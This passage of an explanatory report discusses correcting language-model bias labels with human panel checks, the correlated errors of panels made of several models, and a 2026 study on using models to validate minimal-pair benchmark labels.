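If the model makes many mistakes, the corrected estimate can be noisier than one based on the panel's labels alone. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the model's labels less weight when they predict the human labels poorly. Rare bias is still hard to estimate precisely. Suppose a model flagged 1% of sentences, and the panel checked 500 sentences and found that the model had missed five biased ones and wrongly flagged one. The corrected share would be 1.8%, with a margin of about one percentage point.

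Researchers can also oversample the sentences they expect to be most informative, such as flagged ones. They must then know each sentence's chance of selection and weight the sentence accordingly, as in a related method called design-based supervised learning.

These corrections remove the model's systematic errors but keep the panel's. They also leave individual labels unchanged, so they can improve an estimate of how much bias a website contains without showing which comments to remove.

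### Panels made of models

Another way to save annotators' time is to replace the whole panel with several models. Two studies suggest that this works less well than one would expect from the number of votes, although both used language tasks other than gender bias.

Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, among other tasks. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority label was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single model was more accurate than the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

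All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset, but they were wrong on 9% of those. If the models' errors were independent, all nine would almost never make the same mistake.

Choosing models from different developers helped little, because their errors were nearly as correlated as those of models from the same developer. Asking the models to reason before answering made the correlation slightly stronger. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy, or using the Dawid–Skene method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have if its models made independent errors.

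The human labels for the same items were less correlated, but Kohli drew them from many people's pooled answers, so they resemble the votes of strangers. A few colleagues who trained together might make more similar mistakes. The nine models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer among the strongest, and newer models may make less similar errors.

More recently, *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) tested whether models can find wrong labels in pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with one sentence labelled as acceptable. Native speakers had also chosen the better sentence in each pair, and in 19 of 348 English pairs no more than half of them chose the sentence labelled acceptable. Tang and Qu compared three models with random panels of one, three and five people, using the remaining people's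 votes as the reference.

| English pairs | Agreement with the majority of the remaining people | Share of rejected labels found |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% |
| Three people | 92% | 46% |
| Five people | 93% | 44% |
| Single models choosing between the sentences | 94–95% | 9–20% |
| Majority of the three models | 95% | 11% |

The models agreed with the majority slightly more often than a panel of five people did, but found far fewer of the labels that people rejected. High agreement was easy to reach because most of the original labels were right. In the invented gender-bias check, a model that approved all 100 flags would agree with the panel on 82 and miss all 18 that the panel did not confirm.

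The exact percentages for English are uncertain because there were only 19 rejected labels. The gap was smaller on a French dataset with 112 rejected labels, where the models found 38–46% of them and one person found 50%. When the models rated each sentence separately instead of choosing between two, they found more rejected labels in both languages but also flagged many good ones. On a score combining both kinds of error, no model or panel of models did better than a panel of three people in either language.

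The main model validator also tended to wrongly question pairs that were harder for other models. Tang and Qu tested ten other language models on pairs whose labels people supported, and those models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs the validator had questioned than on the pairs it had accepted. Deleting every pair the validator questioned raised their scores by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number of random pairs. If the same happened with gender bias, cleaning a test set with a model would remove some of the sentences that are hardest for automatic labellers.

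Tang and Qu recommend sending questioned labels to people instead of deleting them. In a gender-bias check, people would also need to read a random sample of the labels the model approved, because the model had approved most of the rejected English labels.
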